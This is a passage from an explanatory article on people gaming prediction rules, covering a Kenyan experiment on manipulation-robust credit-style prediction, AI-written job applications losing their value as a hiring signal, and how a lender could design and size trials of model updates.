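- In simple tasks, the app paid for one kind of behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some tasks deducted money instead.
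- In prediction tasks, which came last, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner.

The researchers used the simple tasks to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. In their model, changing a behaviour by Δ costs a person ½cΔ²/γ, where c depends on the behaviour and γ is the person's skill at gaming. Someone who earns β for each unit then changes the behaviour by γβ/c. With payments in cents, they estimated c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. If paid one cent per text or call, a typical person would therefore send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls.

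People's skill at gaming varied widely, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Most of the loss in predictive accuracy comes from this variation, because if everyone sent 29 more texts, the operator could subtract 29 from each count.

The researchers then fitted two linear rules for each characteristic. The standard rule fits people's behaviour in control weeks. The robust rule chooses its constant α and weights β to fit the behaviour that those weights are expected to cause:

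minimise the average of (y − α − β·(x + expected change))²

Here y is the payment that a person's true characteristic deserves, and x is their normal behaviour. Each rule used at most three features. These are the weights for predicting income, in cents per action:

| Feature | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
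| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on texts sent, which are easy to change, by almost three quarters.

### Noisy responses and a modest gain

In the prediction tasks, the researchers kept the rule secret from some participants and showed others its weights and a calculator for their earnings. People who knew only that the app rewarded high earners made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts on average, and both changes were in the wrong direction. Those who saw the standard rule made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these four changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

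Across all the prediction tasks, 61% of the estimated effects were in the wrong direction when the rule was secret. When it was public, 75% were in the right direction, although only 17% were both in the right direction and statistically significant. Jagadeesan and colleagues model imperfect knowledge as errors that average to zero. The Kenyan results suggest that people's guesses about a secret rule can also err in the same direction, but the evidence is weak because the estimates are so noisy.

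The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what their true characteristics deserved (the root mean squared error):

| | Income, standard | Income, robust | All characteristics, standard | All characteristics, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.57 | $3.58 | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret rule | $3.55 | $3.53 | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Public rule | $3.68 | $3.48 | $4.64 | $4.13 |

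Making the standard rule public raised its error by 23%, while a public robust rule had an error only 9% higher than the secret standard rule's. The 51-cent difference between the two public rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but the difference for income alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

This is the best field evidence that anticipating gaming works, but several things limit what a lender can conclude from it:

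- *The model greatly overestimated the gain.* It predicted an error of $7.78 for the public standard rule and $4.02 for the robust one, a gap more than seven times as large as the real one.
- *The researchers chose favourable cases.* According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed enough, so the average gain may not be typical.
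- *Much of the gain came from an easy target.* In the 2020 version, the robust rule reduced the error by $1.75 for people's usual level of phone activity, but by only about $0.20 each for income and intelligence. Phone use explained under 3% of the variation in either of those, so there was little accuracy to lose.
- *Every response was gaming.* Participants' characteristics were fixed, so the experiment says nothing about improvement. Payments also rose smoothly with the prediction, whereas a loan applicant faces a threshold.

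The researchers simulated repeated refitting using the costs they had measured, but didn't test it on participants. After about four refits, the standard method did nearly as well as the robust one. Further refits made it worse, and at predicting intelligence it ended up less accurate than with no refits.

They also tried to estimate the costs more cheaply by asking 171 people, mostly online survey workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The answers correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, the model predicted that a robust rule based on the survey would reduce the income error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment. For intelligence, the survey brought no improvement. A lender that can't run an experiment could start by surveying its loan officers, as long as it then checks the resulting rule on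 real applicants.

### Signals that lost their value

Gaming outside experiments can cost far more. Camacho and Conover documented manipulation of Colombia's poverty score, with a spike of families at the eligibility limit. Björkegren and colleagues note that this manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The score used signs of poverty that somebody could misreport without making a family any poorer. People sometimes misreport such signs themselves. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey.

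In these cases, people responded to a rule. A feature can also lose its value because it becomes easier to change while the rule stays the same. In the Kenyan model, a person's change is γβ/c, so halving the cost c doubles the change even if the weight β stays constant. Job application letters are a recent example. Tailoring one to the job used to take effort, and employers could treat the letter as an effect feature, a sign of the applicant's ability, but language models can now write one in seconds.

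Galdin and Silbert studied this change in *Making Talk Cheap*, which Tuck School of Business describes in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* They used data from Freelancer.com, where an employer may get around 60 applications within minutes, and measured how closely each application matched the job using a language model. Before such models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored applications. Afterwards they were not, so in effect they had stopped using tailoring as a feature.

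Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications contain no information about ability. Without this feature, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models.

The simulation is an extreme case, because real applications still contain some information. In experiments reported by Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to distinguish skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. A trial should therefore measure decisions and outcomes as well as features, because an employer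 that saw only the better letters might have refitted its model for no reason.

### A trial of an update

Suppose a lender has given advice to rejected applicants and now wants to replace its model. The lender needs to know whether the advice makes people more likely to repay, and whether the new model makes fewer errors once people respond to it.

To answer the first question, the lender can withhold advice from a random group of rejected applicants, while still giving them the reasons that the law requires. It then compares everyone who was offered advice with everyone who wasn't. Comparing only those who followed the advice with those who didn't would confuse the effect of the advice with the effects of determination or need. The lender also has to approve a random sample from both groups regardless of the model's decision, because it can't observe the outcomes of people it rejects.

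For the second question, the lender can release the new model in stages. With 40 branches, it could randomly choose ten to switch in January, ten more in April, and so on. Branches still using the old model show the effect of a recession or a change in demand without the new model. By the autumn, the first branches will also show what happens after people have had months to adapt. Early results alone can make a new model look too good, as with the first refit in the score example.

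The lender should record outcomes separately for first-time applicants and for reapplicants who received advice under the old model, because a combined rate can hide a large gap between the two groups. In the engineer example, 50 mostly unqualified followers lowered the overall rate among graduates only from 55% to 52%, a drop that could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Before the trial starts, the lender should also fix a rule for stopping it. If the lender tests for a difference at the 5% level five times as data accumulate, it has about a 14% chance of finding one at some point when none exists. A simple remedy is to test at the 1% level each time. The rule should cover harm as well, for example by ending the trial if followers' defaults exceed a set number.

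In the Kenyan experiment, participants got the same invitation every week and saw their task only after accepting, so the task could not affect who accepted. They could still drop out by failing to upload their data. A power cut and a fault in the app disrupted the first two weeks of the prediction tasks, and the researchers extended that phase by four weeks. A lender should allow for similar delays.

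Most loan applicants also apply only once, whereas the Kenyans took part for weeks. Björkegren and colleagues therefore repeated their estimates using one randomly chosen week per person. The costs averaged over many draws were almost identical to the original ones. But a lender would have only one draw, and the estimated effect of technical skill varied between draws by far more than the size of the effect.

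### How many people a trial needs

To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people:

| Comparison | Rates | People per group |
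|---|---|---|
| Qualified among original graduates and followers | 55% and 18% | 23 |
| A smaller drop in qualification | 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| Error before and after the first refit, as the lender expects | 20% and 2% | 44 |
| Error before and after the first refit, once people respond | 20% and 18% | 6,030 |

A lender that plans its trial around the improvement it expects on old data would recruit 44 people per group when it needs about 6,000. Testing five times at the 1% level raises the required number further, from 1,560 to about 2,320 in the second row.

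A trial also needs more people when few of them follow the advice. Suppose following it raises a person's chance of repaying from 10% to 50%. If everyone follows it, 17 people per group are enough. If one in ten does, the repayment rate in the advised group rises only to 14%, and the trial needs about 1,030 people per group. A small lender may therefore be able to detect a very harmful update but not a slightly harmful one.

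### How strongly a model moves people

A trial can also measure how much influence the lender has over its applicants. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call this influence *performative power* in a paper of the same name. It is the largest average change that an operator could cause in people's data by any action open to it:

power = maximum over actions f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

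z(u) is person u's data under current conditions, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the operator took action f. In the score example, introducing a threshold of 0.5 leads a fifth of applicants to raise their scores by 0.1 on average, so the average change over all applicants is 0.02.

Performative power differs from the sensitivity ε in the theory of repeated retraining, which measures the change in the data *per unit* of change in the model. A lender whose applicants respond sharply to small adjustments has a high ε, but little performative power if applicants can't change much in total. An operator with low power can do little better than fit its model to current data, while one with high power can gain by steering people, which may or may not be good for them. Hardt and colleagues proposed the measure partly for competition policy, and their theory implies that competitors and outside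 options reduce an operator's power.

A trial gives only a lower limit on this power, because it tests a few actions and another might move people further. Each person also faces only one model at a time, so the trial compares group averages, in which opposite movements cancel out. If half of the applicants raise their scores by 0.1 and the other half lower theirs by 0.1, the average doesn't change. The confused responses to secret rules in Kenya suggest that this can happen in practice.

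### When people learn from each other

The sample sizes above assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. But applicants share what they know, so a trial can understate the response. Suppose the lender in the gaming version tells a random half of its applicants that the threshold is 0.5, and the other half don't know it at first. A fifth of the informed group raise their scores. If half of the other group hear about the threshold from friends, a tenth of that group raise their scores too. The trial shows a difference of 10 percentage points, but telling everyone would lead 20% of applicants to raise their scores.

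Competition for loans can have the opposite effect. Suppose a lender has 100 loans to give, and advised applicants get 60 of them while an equally large group without advice gets 40. The advice appears to have produced 20 extra loans, but the lender would still have only 100 to give if everyone were advised.

Assigning whole branches or towns to each model reduces both problems if people mostly talk to and compete with others in the same place. But applicants in one branch tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With m applicants per branch and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 applicants per branch and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about 3,090 people per group instead of 1,560. That takes 62 branches per group, so the lender with 40 branches could not run it.

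In Kenya, participants who had seen a public rule for a characteristic never later got a secret task for the same characteristic. This prevented them from using what they had seen themselves, but not what other participants told them. A lender that tests what happens when people know a rule cannot make that rule secret again. Björkegren and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of publication in advance from simple tasks, which reveal that a feature might matter but not its weight. For the robust rule, they predicted that publication would raise the error by 9.8%, and it rose by 9.3%. For the standard rule, the kind most lenders use, they overestimated the error by more than $3.
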